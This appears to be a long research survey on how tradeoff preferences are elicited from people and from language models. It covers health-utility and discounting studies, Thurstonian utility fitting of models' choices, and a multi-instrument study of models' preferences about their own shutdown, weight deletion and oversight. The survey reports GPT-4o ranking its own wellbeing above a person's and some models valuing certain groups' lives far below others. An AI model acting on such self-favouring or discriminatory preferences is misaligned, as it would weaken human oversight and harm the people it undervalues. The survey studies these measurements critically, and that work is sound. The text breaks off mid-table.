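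Baron and Ubel (2002), in *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments*, gave 114 people 16 direct questions and 16 person trade-off questions, mixed in random order. In the direct questions, people rated the size of a step, such as the one from normal health to paralysed legs, on a scale where the larger step from normal health to death was 100. In the person trade-offs, they said how many deaths they would have to prevent to do as much good as preventing 100 cases of paralysed legs. The average answers were 47 for the direct question and 49 for the trade-off. Across eight such comparisons, the two formats never differed by more than 7 points, and their overall averages did not differ significantly.

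Baron and Ubel suggest that mixing the questions made people see them as similar. But they had also stated both ends of every range and set up both formats so that answers fell between 0 and 100. Any of these changes could have brought the answers closer together. A second experiment with 68 people, who picked their answers from a row of buttons, found the trade-off answers slightly but significantly higher.

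Close agreement between the formats does not mean the numbers are right, because both formats contained the same errors. In the direct format, the step from normal health to paralysed legs averaged 47 and the step from paralysed legs to death averaged 61. These two steps make up the whole distance from normal health to death, so they should add up to 100. They added up to 108 in the direct format and 112 in the trade-off format.

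People's answers also differed too little between large and small ratios. If leg paralysis is half as bad as paralysis of all four limbs, and paralysis of all four limbs is half as bad as death, then leg paralysis should be a quarter as bad as death. In both formats, answers to the third comparison were on average about one and a half times the product of the other two. Someone who answered "about half" to every question would produce this pattern. So two question types can agree partly because people give answers near the middle of the range in both.

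Some answers expressed a principle more than an estimate. When both options involved saving lives, people often answered exactly 100, as if saving someone who would be left paralysed were worth as much as saving someone who would be fully healthy. In the first experiment this happened in about 15% of such comparisons, compared with 7 or 8% of the others, and more often in the person trade-off than in the direct question. Careless rounding cannot explain much of it, because answers of 100 became more common in the second experiment, where the buttons included 99. When the researchers asked outright, more people endorsed equality than had answered 100. Similarly, someone who says that a friend counts exactly as much as they do may be expressing a moral view without being willing to give up $10 for the friend to get $10.

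### Money now or later

Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, compared exchange-rate questions with choices. In their first study, people imagined that their city would pay every citizen a $300 rebate now or a different sum in 1, 10 or 50 years. One group filled in the later sum that would be just as good as $300 now. Another made a fixed list of choices on a single page. For a third, a program adjusted the choices after each response to find the sum at which the person switched between now and later. Other participants answered the same questions about payments they would have to make. The analysis included the 316 of 516 people who passed an attention check.

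The researchers turned each answer into a discount rate k with the formula

value now = later amount / (1 + k × years of delay)

At k = 0.75, for example, $300 now is worth as much as $525 in a year. The second study put similar questions to 276 people recruited online, with delays of six months, one year and ten years. These are the median rates for receiving money, with the one-year sums that they imply:

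| | Filling in the amount | Fixed list of choices | Adjusting choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, k | 0.75 | 1.59 | 2.55 |
| Study 1, sum equal to $300 now | $525 | $777 | $1,065 |
| Study 2, k | 1.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Study 2, sum equal to $300 now | $822 | $546 | $543 |

Choices made people look less patient than matching in the first study and more patient in the second. Hardisty and colleagues attribute this reversal to the range of options offered, which people may have taken as a hint about what was reasonable. The delayed sums in the choices went up to $85,000 in the first study but only $10,000 on the fixed list in the second. The two studies also used different participants and delays, so the reversal alone does not prove this explanation. But in an earlier experiment with people from the same pool as the first study, the list offered at most $410 later instead of $250 now, and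 the median discount rate was only 0.28.

People who filled in amounts saw no such list. In the first study, however, everyone later answered in a second format, and people who made choices first filled in larger amounts than people who filled in amounts first. Answers in the two formats still correlated at 0.52, so people who looked impatient in one tended to look impatient in the other.

Because the formats give different estimates of how patient people are, Hardisty and colleagues tested which one better predicts what people do. Their second study included 19 outcomes, among them smoking, savings, credit card late fees, flossing, and a choice between a $100 gift certificate today and a $200 one in a year. One participant actually received the certificate they chose. Discount rates from choices had an average correlation of about 0.18 with these outcomes, compared with about 0.10 for rates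 from filled-in amounts. Both correlations are weak, accounting for about 3% and 1% of the variation in an outcome, respectively.

Choice formats did not always predict better than filled-in amounts. For the gift certificates, filled-in amounts for money received correlated at 0.42, slightly better than the 0.38 and 0.37 from the two choice formats. In the first study, the correlations for a similar choice were 0.07 for filled-in amounts and 0.68 for the fixed list. With only about 90 people per format in the second study, any single correlation could easily be off by 0.2. Choices may predict better partly because many of the outcomes are themselves choices, as the researchers had expected.

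In contrast, *Supervised Machine Learning for Eliciting Individual Demand* (2019) found a small advantage for stated prices over choices. Participants stated how much they would pay for each of 20 items and made 190 choices between pairs of options. The stated prices predicted demand slightly better than the choices in the main analysis and much better in a comparison between groups. Participants took about eight seconds to state a price and about two to make a choice, but the instructions for stating prices took more than three times as long to read as those for making choices. Including the instructions, each task took between seven and eight minutes. On this evidence, neither format always predicts better, although a stated amount can carry more information than a single choice if people understand the task.

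### Is one format the right one?

One argument for exchange-rate questions is that they resemble the decisions the numbers will be used for. A hospital dividing its budget has to trade some patients' interests against others', and a person trade-off question presents the same problem. Some health economists have argued that the answers should therefore count as a measure of social value, including fairness, and need not match what people say about how bad an illness is. In Ubel, Richardson and Baron (2002), *Exploring the role of order effects in person trade-off elicitations*, people compared saving the lives of patients with paraplegia with saving those of other patients. When this was the first question, most people gave equal priority to patients who were already paralysed before they fell ill, but if the illness would cause the paralysis, most gave priority to the patients who would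 recover fully. The patients with paraplegia would end up in the same condition in both cases, but someone could reasonably think it unfair to hold an existing disability against them.

Baron and Ubel reply that even a measure of social value has to be consistent if people are to act on it. Suppose treatment A saves a life but leaves the patient blind, treatment B cures blindness, and treatment C saves a life and preserves sight. A respondent who thinks all lives count equally may say that giving A to ten people is as good as giving C to ten, and that giving B to ten is half as good as either. If these values add up, giving ten people A and then B is worth as much as giving 15 people C. A hospital following these answers would prefer A and B for ten people to C for 14, even though the first plan saves ten people with their sight and the second saves 14. Someone who did not know which group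 they would be in should want the second plan. The respondent could avoid this result by denying that the values add up, and Baron and Ubel grant that sometimes they may not. But then the hospital cannot combine the answers into a budget and has to ask about every decision separately.

They consider direct comparison a workable alternative, as long as the question states both ranges and the researcher checks the answers for consistency. Direct comparison produced fewer answers of exact equality, and those answers were a major reason the parts added up to more than the whole. Without those precautions, a direct question can go badly wrong, as the scale in the earlier experiment shows.

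Other researchers treat choices as the standard. In *Beyond the single binary choice format for eliciting willingness to accept*, Fanghella, Fezzi and colleagues (2025) studied how much compensation people want if a wind farm is built in their municipality, using a single yes-or-no choice as the benchmark. They found strong evidence that open-ended questions, where people name the sum themselves, gave different results, including in a version that economic theory suggested should encourage truthful answers. But this difference means the open-ended answers are wrong only if the benchmark is right, and a choice can depend on the other options offered or on which feature stands out.

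All these positions assume there is a correct number to find. O'Donoghue and colleagues note an alternative, that people construct their preferences while answering. In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Frederick (2003) surveyed 401 people about saving lives now or in future generations. Earlier researchers had asked people to choose between life-saving programmes and concluded that the public cares much less about future lives. Frederick found that this apparent preference changed dramatically depending on the question. He suspected that people take a choice between fewer lives now and more lives later as a hint that they should discount the later ones, since otherwise there would be little reason to ask.

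In the results on money and time, people's answers in one format predict their answers in another and, to some extent, whether they smoke or pay off their credit cards, so they must bring something stable to the question. Hardisty and colleagues conclude that preferences are partly constructed and partly a lasting difference between people. If preferences were entirely constructed, every format would be equally valid and it would make no sense to look for the best one. Some of the disagreement between formats could also come from random error that is larger in one format than in another, rather than from construction.

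How people react to their own inconsistencies is evidence about how much they construct their values when asked. Baron and colleagues interviewed 22 people, pointed out contradictions in their answers and asked them to revise the numbers only if they could do so honestly. Almost all thought it reasonable to try. The average disagreement between the scale and the person trade-off then fell from 0.187 to 0.151, mostly because people lowered their answers on the scale. In another experiment, with 60 students, practice at making answers consistent in one direct format also made answers in the other somewhat more consistent, even for a new set of conditions.

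Baron and colleagues take this as a sign that people have an internal scale, that some questions distort it, and that training removes part of the distortion. This would explain why the two formats moved closer together, although four-fifths of the disagreement remained. But the interviews could also have helped people form a more coherent view than they had before. The researchers say they assume that an internal scale exists, and that they do not know whether people learned anything that would improve later judgements.

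An independent way to identify mistakes would help settle which answers deserve more trust, but economists have not agreed on one. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tried three methods on choices between gambles. They looked for specific misunderstandings, asked people how confident they were, and checked whether the same patterns appeared in a related task where those patterns were clearly mistakes. The methods identified different choices as mistakes and had conflicting implications for which attitudes to risk were legitimate.

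## How exchange rates are derived from a language model's choices

A language model can answer thousands of questions in a day, so researchers can infer its tradeoffs from its choices alone, without asking it for a number. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with models available in early 2025. They reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. That figure comes from two rounds of curve fitting, not from any single answer, and the second round can turn a mild preference into an extreme rate.

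### From choices to utilities

Each question described two outcomes, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. The researchers usually asked each question 20 times at temperature 1.0, ten times with the options in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

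Mazeika and colleagues needed to present the options in both orders because models often stick to one letter when the options are close. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", whichever option that was, but it stopped doing so when the money rose to $10,000 or fell to $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B" in close cases. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it, and averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50–50 preference. They point out that utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict other choices much better. But averaging would also remove a meaningless habit of favouring one letter, so the better predictions don't show which explanation is right. The car example is stronger evidence of indifference, because GPT-4o stopped favouring "A" once one option was clearly better.

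The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives every outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ. Each time the question comes up, the utility of each outcome is a random draw from a normal distribution around its mean, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

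where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. Suppose that saving 100 people from one country has a mean utility 0.4 higher than saving 100 from another, and that both outcomes have a spread of 0.5. The fraction is 0.4/0.71, or about 0.57, so the language model should choose the first country 71% of the time.

Software searches for the means and spreads that best reproduce the observed percentages. The main experiments used 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of them, chosen by an algorithm that favours pairs whose outcomes have similar utilities and have been compared few times so far. They then tested the fitted utilities on pairs the software had not used. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% when the answers came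 from a random generator.

The unit of utility is arbitrary. Doubling every mean and every spread would not change the predicted percentages, so a gap of 0.4 is meaningful only relative to the spreads or to other gaps.

### From utilities to exchange rates

To get an exchange rate, the researchers include quantities in the outcomes, such as different numbers of people saved from each country. They fit a separate curve for each country:

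U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people and ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln(1) is zero, b is the utility of saving one person. The coefficient a measures how strongly utility responds to N, and each doubling of N adds 0.69a to utility. This coefficient differs from the slope of a respondent's matching answers, which compares one amount with another.

Two outcomes are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If both countries have the same a, this happens when

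a × ln(N₁) + b₁ = a × ln(N₂) + b₂

and therefore

N₁ / N₂ = exp( (b₂ − b₁) / a )

Suppose b is 0.4 higher for the second country than for the first. If a is 1, one life from the second country is worth exp(0.4), or about 1.5, lives from the first. If a is 0.2, that life is worth exp(2), or about 7.4, lives from the first. The table adds other values of a and shows how often the model would choose to save 200 people over 100 from the same country, again with every spread at 0.5.

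| a | Chooses 200 people over 100 | Lives from the first country worth one from the second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 55 |

In every row, the model chooses the second country 71% of the time when the numbers of people are equal. The exchange rate rises from 1.2 to 55 only because the model's choices respond less to the number of lives from one row to the next. If going from 100 people to 200 barely affects the choice, it takes a very large number of people to outweigh even a slight preference between countries. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between groups or from near-indifference to quantity. People can be insensitive to amounts too. In Baron and Ubel's study of medical treatments, ratings barely changed when the price quadrupled.

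When the two curves have different values of a, there is no single rate. Suppose a is 0.2 for the first country and 1 for the second, and b is still 0.4 higher for the second. Matching one person from the second country then takes 7.4 people from the first. But one person from the first country matches 0.67 people from the second, a rate of only 1.5 to one. Mazeika and colleagues describe their solution in words, as combining "forward and backward comparisons" so that the final rates are reciprocal. A geometric mean of the two rates, for example, would give 3.3. The single published number would not show that the model's tradeoff depends on how many lives are at stake.

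### The findings of early 2025

The coherence experiments covered 23 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. A single set of utilities described the choices of more capable models more accurately. Across models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Larger models also contradicted themselves less. The reported rate of cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, was below 1% for the largest models.

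The published exchange rates are mainly for GPT-4o. In the chart of lives by country, Nigeria ranked highest, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China and Japan, then four European countries, with the United States last. The ten-to-one rate means that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to Pirate Wires, an online publication, the same chart shows GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. GPT-4o would also trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. When the outcomes were years of healthy life for particular individuals, it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Those rates varied so much that the axis of their chart runs from 0.00001 to 1,000.

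The ten-to-one rate could reflect a strong preference or a weak one, and readers who see only the rate can't tell which. If a is 1, the gap in utility between one Japanese and one American life is 2.3, and with spreads of 0.5 the model would almost always save the Japanese person. If a is 0.2, the gap is 0.46, and with the same spreads the model would save the American about a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny any such preference when someone asks it directly.

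### Newer models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They fitted separate utilities for saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9%. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, averaged 93.6%, so this kind of coherence no longer requires a very large model. The comparison with GPT-4o's 92.0% is loose, because many of the new pairs differed in the number of lives saved, which makes them easier to predict than pairs of unrelated outcomes, such as those involving kayaks and asteroids.

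Zhou and Ackerman list each model's highest and lowest utilities, which are enough to estimate some rough exchange rates. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian has a utility of −2.57 and saving 1,000 has a utility of 2.49. Dividing the difference of 5.06 by ln(1,000) gives a = 0.73. Saving one atheist has a utility of −2.61, which is 0.04 lower than saving one Christian. If a is the same for both groups, one Christian life is worth about 1.06 atheist lives. By the same calculation, one Christian life is worth 1.5 Hindu lives. These rates are much less extreme than GPT-4o's rate of ten Christians to one atheist, and Christians no longer rank last. But they come from another developer's model and a different set of outcomes, so they don't show that newer models in general have become more even-handed.

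Kimi K2.5's utilities for saving animals show how unstable the rates can be. Saving two humans has a utility of 1.82 and saving 60 has a utility of 2.36, so a is only 0.16. Saving 60 African elephants has a utility of 1.79, which makes it equivalent to saving 1.7 humans. If that utility were 0.3 higher, it would be equivalent to saving 11 humans. The same increase in one of DeepSeek's utilities for religious groups would change a rate by a factor of only 1.5.

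Zhou and Ackerman checked whether saving more members of the same group had a higher utility. It nearly always did, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between number and utility. But that correlation measures only whether utility rises with number. It would be just as high for a curve that rises very slowly, the kind that produces extreme exchange rates.

They also ran the choices at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time. A Thurstonian model estimates the distance between two utilities from how often the less preferred option wins, so when choices almost always follow a ranking, many different spacings between the utilities predict them equally well. The values of a for DeepSeek and Kimi are therefore uncertain, and so are the rates calculated from them.

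Another rerun, which Pirate Wires republished, calculated exchange rates between lives by race, sex and immigration status for models released in 2025. GPT-5's rates between racial groups were close to one, except that it valued white people's lives at about a twentieth of the others. Grok 4 Fast valued lives nearly equally across both race and sex. Newer models could thus still show large inequalities, but these differed greatly between models and depended on which groups were compared.

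In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) also fitted Thurstonian utilities, using 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they placed the choices inside different writing tasks, the outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. Hung used the 2025 forced-choice prompt word for word as one of five instruments. Six of the eight models Hung tested were newer than those Mazeika and colleagues tested.

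The Center for AI Safety, where most of the *Utility Engineering* researchers are based, uses a related method in its *AI Values Dashboard*, which covers models including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The models compare people, companies and countries by answering questions such as whose growing influence they would welcome more. Each pair appears once in each order, and the model gives a brief reason before choosing.

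The dashboard ranks the results with a Bradley-Terry model, which is much like the Thurstonian model but has no separate spread for each outcome, and converts the scores to the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of 100 points means the language model should choose the higher-ranked option about 64% of the time. Because the questions contain no quantities, there is no value of *a* for converting a difference in score into a number of lives or dollars. The dashboard can therefore show that a language model favours one country over another, but it can't give an exchange rate.

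### What a derived rate assumes

The method assumes that each outcome has the same distribution of utility whatever it is compared with. Mazeika and colleagues support this by showing that the fitted utilities accurately predict choices on held-out pairs and that preference cycles are rare. They also trained simple linear predictors on the internal activity of Llama models, recorded as the models processed a description of a single outcome. In larger models, these predictors were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. This is useful evidence because it means that information about how an outcome will fare in a choice is present before the model receives the alternative. However, they trained and tested the predictors on the same type of question.

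Accuracy on random pairs is a weaker test of exchange rates. The 500 outcomes included many easy comparisons, but a rate depends on the hard ones, where two groups are nearly equal in value. Qi and colleagues' comparison of sliders had the same limitation, because participants made decisions about both close relatives and adversaries. Predicting which option is chosen also doesn't require estimating the size of the utility gap correctly.

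To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers asked the questions in seven languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels, rephrased the request and put unrelated software code before it. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, and those from different temperature settings correlated at above 0.99. But utilities can correlate strongly even when exchange rates change, just as Cronbach's α can be high even when the average welfare tradeoff ratio changes. The utilities run from about −3 to 3, so raising every utility for one country by 0.2 would barely affect a correlation across hundreds of outcomes. If a is 0.2, the same increase would multiply that country's exchange rate by 2.7.

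The prompts also describe outcomes relative to a baseline that they never specify, so the model has to assume one. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured, for instance, might assign little value to news of a cure. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found little distortion in practice. They say a shared baseline could make comparisons between models more reliable.

The method also assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of quantity, so going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The Thurstonian step doesn't require that shape, but Mazeika and colleagues found that it closely fitted GPT-4o's utilities for wellbeing. They left out any group or individual for which the mean squared error of the fit exceeded 0.05. This is sensible, but with an error just below the cut-off, the curve still typically misses each point by 0.22.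 When a is 0.2, that changes the matching quantity threefold. Fitting the curve to several quantities averages out some of the error, but it can't remove an error shared by every quantity for one country.

Forced choice doesn't allow a model to answer that two groups deserve equal treatment or that it won't rank lives, so researchers must decide how to score a reply that breaks the rules. Zhou and Ackerman count such a reply as half a vote for each option, which pulls the two utilities together, while the dashboard drops it. The two methods therefore measure preferences differently even when the question is identical.

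A model that refuses on principle to compare lives might answer "A" every time. Averaging over the two orders would give 50% for every pair, including 1 life against 1,000, so the parameter a would be close to zero. Any small irregularity in the remaining answers could then produce an enormous exchange rate, even though the model had refused to make the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a utility function can represent strict moral rules only if some values are infinite.

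A rate that passes all these tests still describes only choices between written options. To see whether the utilities predict anything else, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that utilities fitted to choices between two options carry over to open-ended answers, though saving a painting was still a hypothetical choice.

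Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities affect the quality of a model's work. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, then compared pieces written for the two kinds of outcome. Excluding ties, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Telling the models directly to make a strong effort produced the winning piece 76.8% of the time, which shows that they were capable of doing better.

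The fitted utilities may still accurately describe forced choices despite this result, because a model trained to do every task well might ignore the prize and still rank outcomes consistently. But Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. So even an accurately estimated exchange rate of ten to one would not be enough to predict that a model would work harder to save one group than another.

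## One language model asked in several question types

A language model can answer one type of question very consistently and still give different answers to another type. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to forced choices predicted other forced choices well. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, asked about tradeoffs in a different way and found coherent preferences in only 5 of 48 tests. But the two studies also used different models and outcomes, so question type is only one possible reason their results differ. Hung isolated the effect of question type by using five instruments to ask the same models about the same outcomes.

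### The five instruments

All 15 outcomes concern the model itself. They include shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, human oversight, criticism, repetitive work, free time, and memory that lasts between conversations. With eight models and five repeats, the design required 11,400 scored questions.

| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described outcomes | Thurstonian utility |
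| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two outcomes it is about to pick | Thurstonian utility |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points while a penalty rises on a numbered scale | Switch point |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with the penalty graded in words | Switch point |
| Exchange rate | States the rate at which one outcome trades against another | Logarithm of the rate |

The two ramps are based on a game from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). The model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to maximise its points. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, which becomes more severe from one prompt to the next. The switch point is the severity at which the model stops picking 3. In the version with a pleasant outcome, such as free time, the model instead gets a reward for picking 2. The method resembles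 the series of choices that Delton and colleagues gave students.

### How much changes with the instrument

Hung's statistical method requires a score for every combination of model, outcome and instrument. Three models are missing some scores because Hermes hit the length limit in 32.4% of its responses, Claude refused many questions, and some of Llama's answers were malformed. The main results therefore cover the other five: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

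Because the instruments produce scores in different units, Hung first standardised them. For each model and instrument, this means subtracting the average over the 15 outcomes and dividing by the spread. A score of 1 for free time then means that the model's score for free time was one standard deviation above its average for that instrument. Hung then divided the variation in these scores into five parts:

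| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some outcomes score higher for all models in all instruments | 17.9% |
| An instrument raises or lowers an outcome for all models | 29.7% |
| A model differs from the others on an outcome in all instruments | 2.7% |
| A model differs from the others on an outcome in some instruments only | 18.6% |
| The same question gets different answers when repeated | 31.1% |

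The third and fourth rows together contain all the stable differences between models' preferences. The fourth row makes up 87.6% of their total, so most of what looks distinctive about a model in one instrument does not appear in the others.

Noise alone would make the instruments appear to disagree somewhat. To estimate how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences and expressed it through all five instruments. The instrument-dependent share averaged 27.8% in these simulations, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain the 87.6%.

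The same figures give the generalisability coefficient, the share of variance in a measured profile that would reappear with a new draw of instruments and repeats:

coefficient = M / (M + F/i + R/(i × r))

Here M is the part of a model's distinctive preferences that stays the same across instruments, F is the part that changes with the instrument, and R is the variation between repeats. The number of instruments is i, and the number of repeats of each is r. With M = 0.0279, F = 0.1963 and R = 0.3279, the result is 0.348 for five instruments with five repeats of each, and 0.051 for one instrument used once.

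Hung applies the second figure to earlier studies that used a single instrument. This is a little harsh, because some of them repeated each question 50 times, but repeats help very little. Even with unlimited repeats, the coefficient for one instrument would reach only 0.124, because repeats don't reduce F. Doubling the repeats in Hung's own study would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for measurements used to make decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

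These coefficients measure what distinguishes one model from the others. Someone studying a single model also wants the part of its ranking that it shares with other models. If the first two rows of the table are added to the calculation, the share that stays the same across instruments is (17.9 + 2.7) / (17.9 + 2.7 + 29.7 + 18.6), or about 30%. That is much higher than 12.4%, though the instrument still accounts for most of the ranking. The difference arises because the five models have similar preferences. Their average profiles correlate at between 0.62 and 0.95, so there is little distinctive for any instrument to detect.

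### Which instruments agree

Hung also averaged the scores over all eight models and compared how the instruments ordered the 15 outcomes. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, which is unsurprising because predicting one's choice between two outcomes is nearly the same task as making it. The numerical and verbal ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal ramp.

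These last two figures are imprecise because they come from only 15 outcomes. If the outcomes were a random sample, a measured correlation of 0.01 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The instruments could therefore agree moderately, but not nearly as well as two versions of the same question do.

The correlation of −0.29 may also reflect a mistake. Keeling and colleagues' verbal wording covered penalties, so Hung had to write a new version for some favourable outcomes. Both negative correlations in the study involve this verbal ramp. Hung checked the direction of the scores beforehand but cannot rule out an error. The whole verbal ramp is unlikely to have been reversed, because correcting it would change its correlation with the numerical ramp from 0.86 to −0.86. An error limited to the favourable outcomes is more plausible. The main result doesn't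 depend on the verbal ramp, since the 87.6% stayed above 81% when Hung removed any one of the five instruments.

People's rankings changed less than the model's. The three question types that Baron and colleagues used for blindness and deafness produced very different figures but the same order for the four conditions. That order was partly obvious, since being blind is worse than being blind in one eye. Criticism, retirement and parallel copies of oneself have no equally obvious order, so people might also rank them differently depending on the question type.

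Part of the disagreement may come from real differences between the tasks. In a ramp, the model has instructions to maximise points, so a model that follows instructions closely will accept penalties it would avoid in a forced choice, where it has no other goal. It could dislike shutdown equally in both. Hung's method counts the difference as an effect of the instrument, which describes the scores correctly but does not show that the model has no stable view of shutdown.

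*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another interpretation, in which a single model's inconsistent choices reflect a mixture of several orderings, each of which may be consistent. If different question types bring out different orderings, a model's choices could be consistent within each type but inconsistent across types. Hung's data fit this idea but do not test it.

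### The outcome that survived

The generalisability coefficient varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.894 for human oversight, so the instruments largely agreed about which models accept oversight more readily. It was 0.769 for criticism, 0.746 for the properties of a successor model, and only 0.305 for shutdown.

The coefficient was zero for four outcomes: deletion of weights, reduced computing power, memory between conversations and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. The instruments gave such different results for these outcomes that Hung could not detect any lasting difference between the five models. A zero therefore does not mean the models were indifferent. Results varied more by instrument for deletion of weights than for any other outcome.

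The result for oversight is encouraging, but it is the highest of 15 estimates, each based on only five models, and some of those estimates would be high by chance. Like Cronbach's α, the coefficient also would not fall if one instrument made all five models look more willing to accept oversight.

### What the standardised scores leave out

Standardising removes any overall difference in level or strength between instruments, so Hung's study can show that the order and relative spacing of outcomes change, but not whether a particular exchange rate is twice as high in one instrument as in another.

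Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked two types of question about flights, apartments and hotels, both answered in dollars. In the first, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, they gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally good.

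The answers should be consistent with each other. If the user would pay at most $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and both cost $300, the price of the second could rise by $100 before the user stopped preferring it. Ford and colleagues found large discrepancies, particularly between the two question types, and these persisted when they averaged repeated answers. No single set of dollar values could reproduce the models' answers. The test assumes that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price, which is reasonable for modest sums. The test concerns the models' estimates of somebody else's preferences, but it shows that question formats can produce conflicting amounts as well as conflicting rankings.

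Hung's study also has practical limits. It was part of a short research sprint, and Hung collected the data in 102 minutes, through one service and in one language. Hung planned a task to observe the models' behaviour but did not have time to build it. Hung fixed the main analysis rules in the project's own repository before the run, which gives some protection against choosing a method to suit the result. In 13 recalculations that left out parts of the data or changed the scoring, the instrument-dependent share stayed between 77.7% and 93.4%, so the general conclusion is fairly robust for these five models and instruments. Applying the 87.6% figure to other models, outcomes or questions would still be unwise.

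### What does an answer of zero mean?

The exchange-rate question comes closest to asking a model for a value tradeoff, and it worked worst. 71.9% of the answers were usable, but that includes exact zeros, which made up all of Claude's scored answers and 96% of Gemini's. Gemini's zeros alone were about 12% of all the exchange-rate questions, so at most about 60% of the questions got a usable, nonzero number.

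A zero could be a real value. If a question asks how many hours of free time would make up for an hour of repetitive work, a model that doesn't mind repetitive work could sensibly answer zero. A model that cares about none of the 15 outcomes could answer zero every time, but it should also have no consistent ranking in the other instruments. Averaged over all five instruments, Claude's profile correlated at 0.50 to 0.54 with those of four other models, and Gemini's agreed with several others even more closely. This counts against complete indifference, though both models might have preferences too weak for them to give a nonzero answer.

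An answer of zero could also be a refusal expressed as a number. This is plausible for Claude, which often refused openly, but less so for Gemini, which almost never refused. People sometimes do something similar, as when Baron and Ubel's respondents answered exactly 100 on principle.

Or the models may have misunderstood the question. A model could take a request for a rate as a question about whether it has a personal stake in the outcomes, and answer that it has none. It is also unclear whether the zeros represent an equal exchange or a refusal to give anything up, which are very different preferences. Hung records the logarithm of the rate, which is zero when the rate is one and the two outcomes trade equally. A rate of zero has no logarithm.

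Asking the question in both directions would help reveal inconsistent answers. A model that gives zero as the amount of free time needed to make up for repetitive work should not also give zero as the amount of repetitive work needed to cancel out free time, unless it is indifferent to both. A separate option to decline would help distinguish refusals from values. Hung suggests asking for an answer within fixed limits, which would probably yield more numerical answers, but the limits could influence them.

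Gemini stayed in the main analysis, so its zeros also affect the statistics. After standardisation, the 4% of its answers that were not zero determined its entire exchange-rate ranking, which is likely to be mostly noise and to disagree with the others. This may have raised the instrument-dependent share, but it was not the main cause, because the share stayed high when either the exchange-rate instrument or any single model was left out.

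### The same game in numbers and words

The 0.86 correlation between Hung's two ramps suggests that changing numbers to words matters less than changing the whole task. Keeling and colleagues compared numbers with words in nine models from 2024 and earlier. In their game, picking 3 brought a momentary pain, described either by a rating from 1 to 10 or in words on an eight-step scale from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They repeated both versions with pleasure as a reward for picking 2, and ran every prompt 50 times.

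Without pain or pleasure in the prompt, all nine models took the three points every time. Four of them showed a clear tradeoff in at least one version, meaning that most of their answers switched once the pain or pleasure became strong enough:

| Model | Pain, numbers | Pain, words | Pleasure, numbers | Pleasure, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
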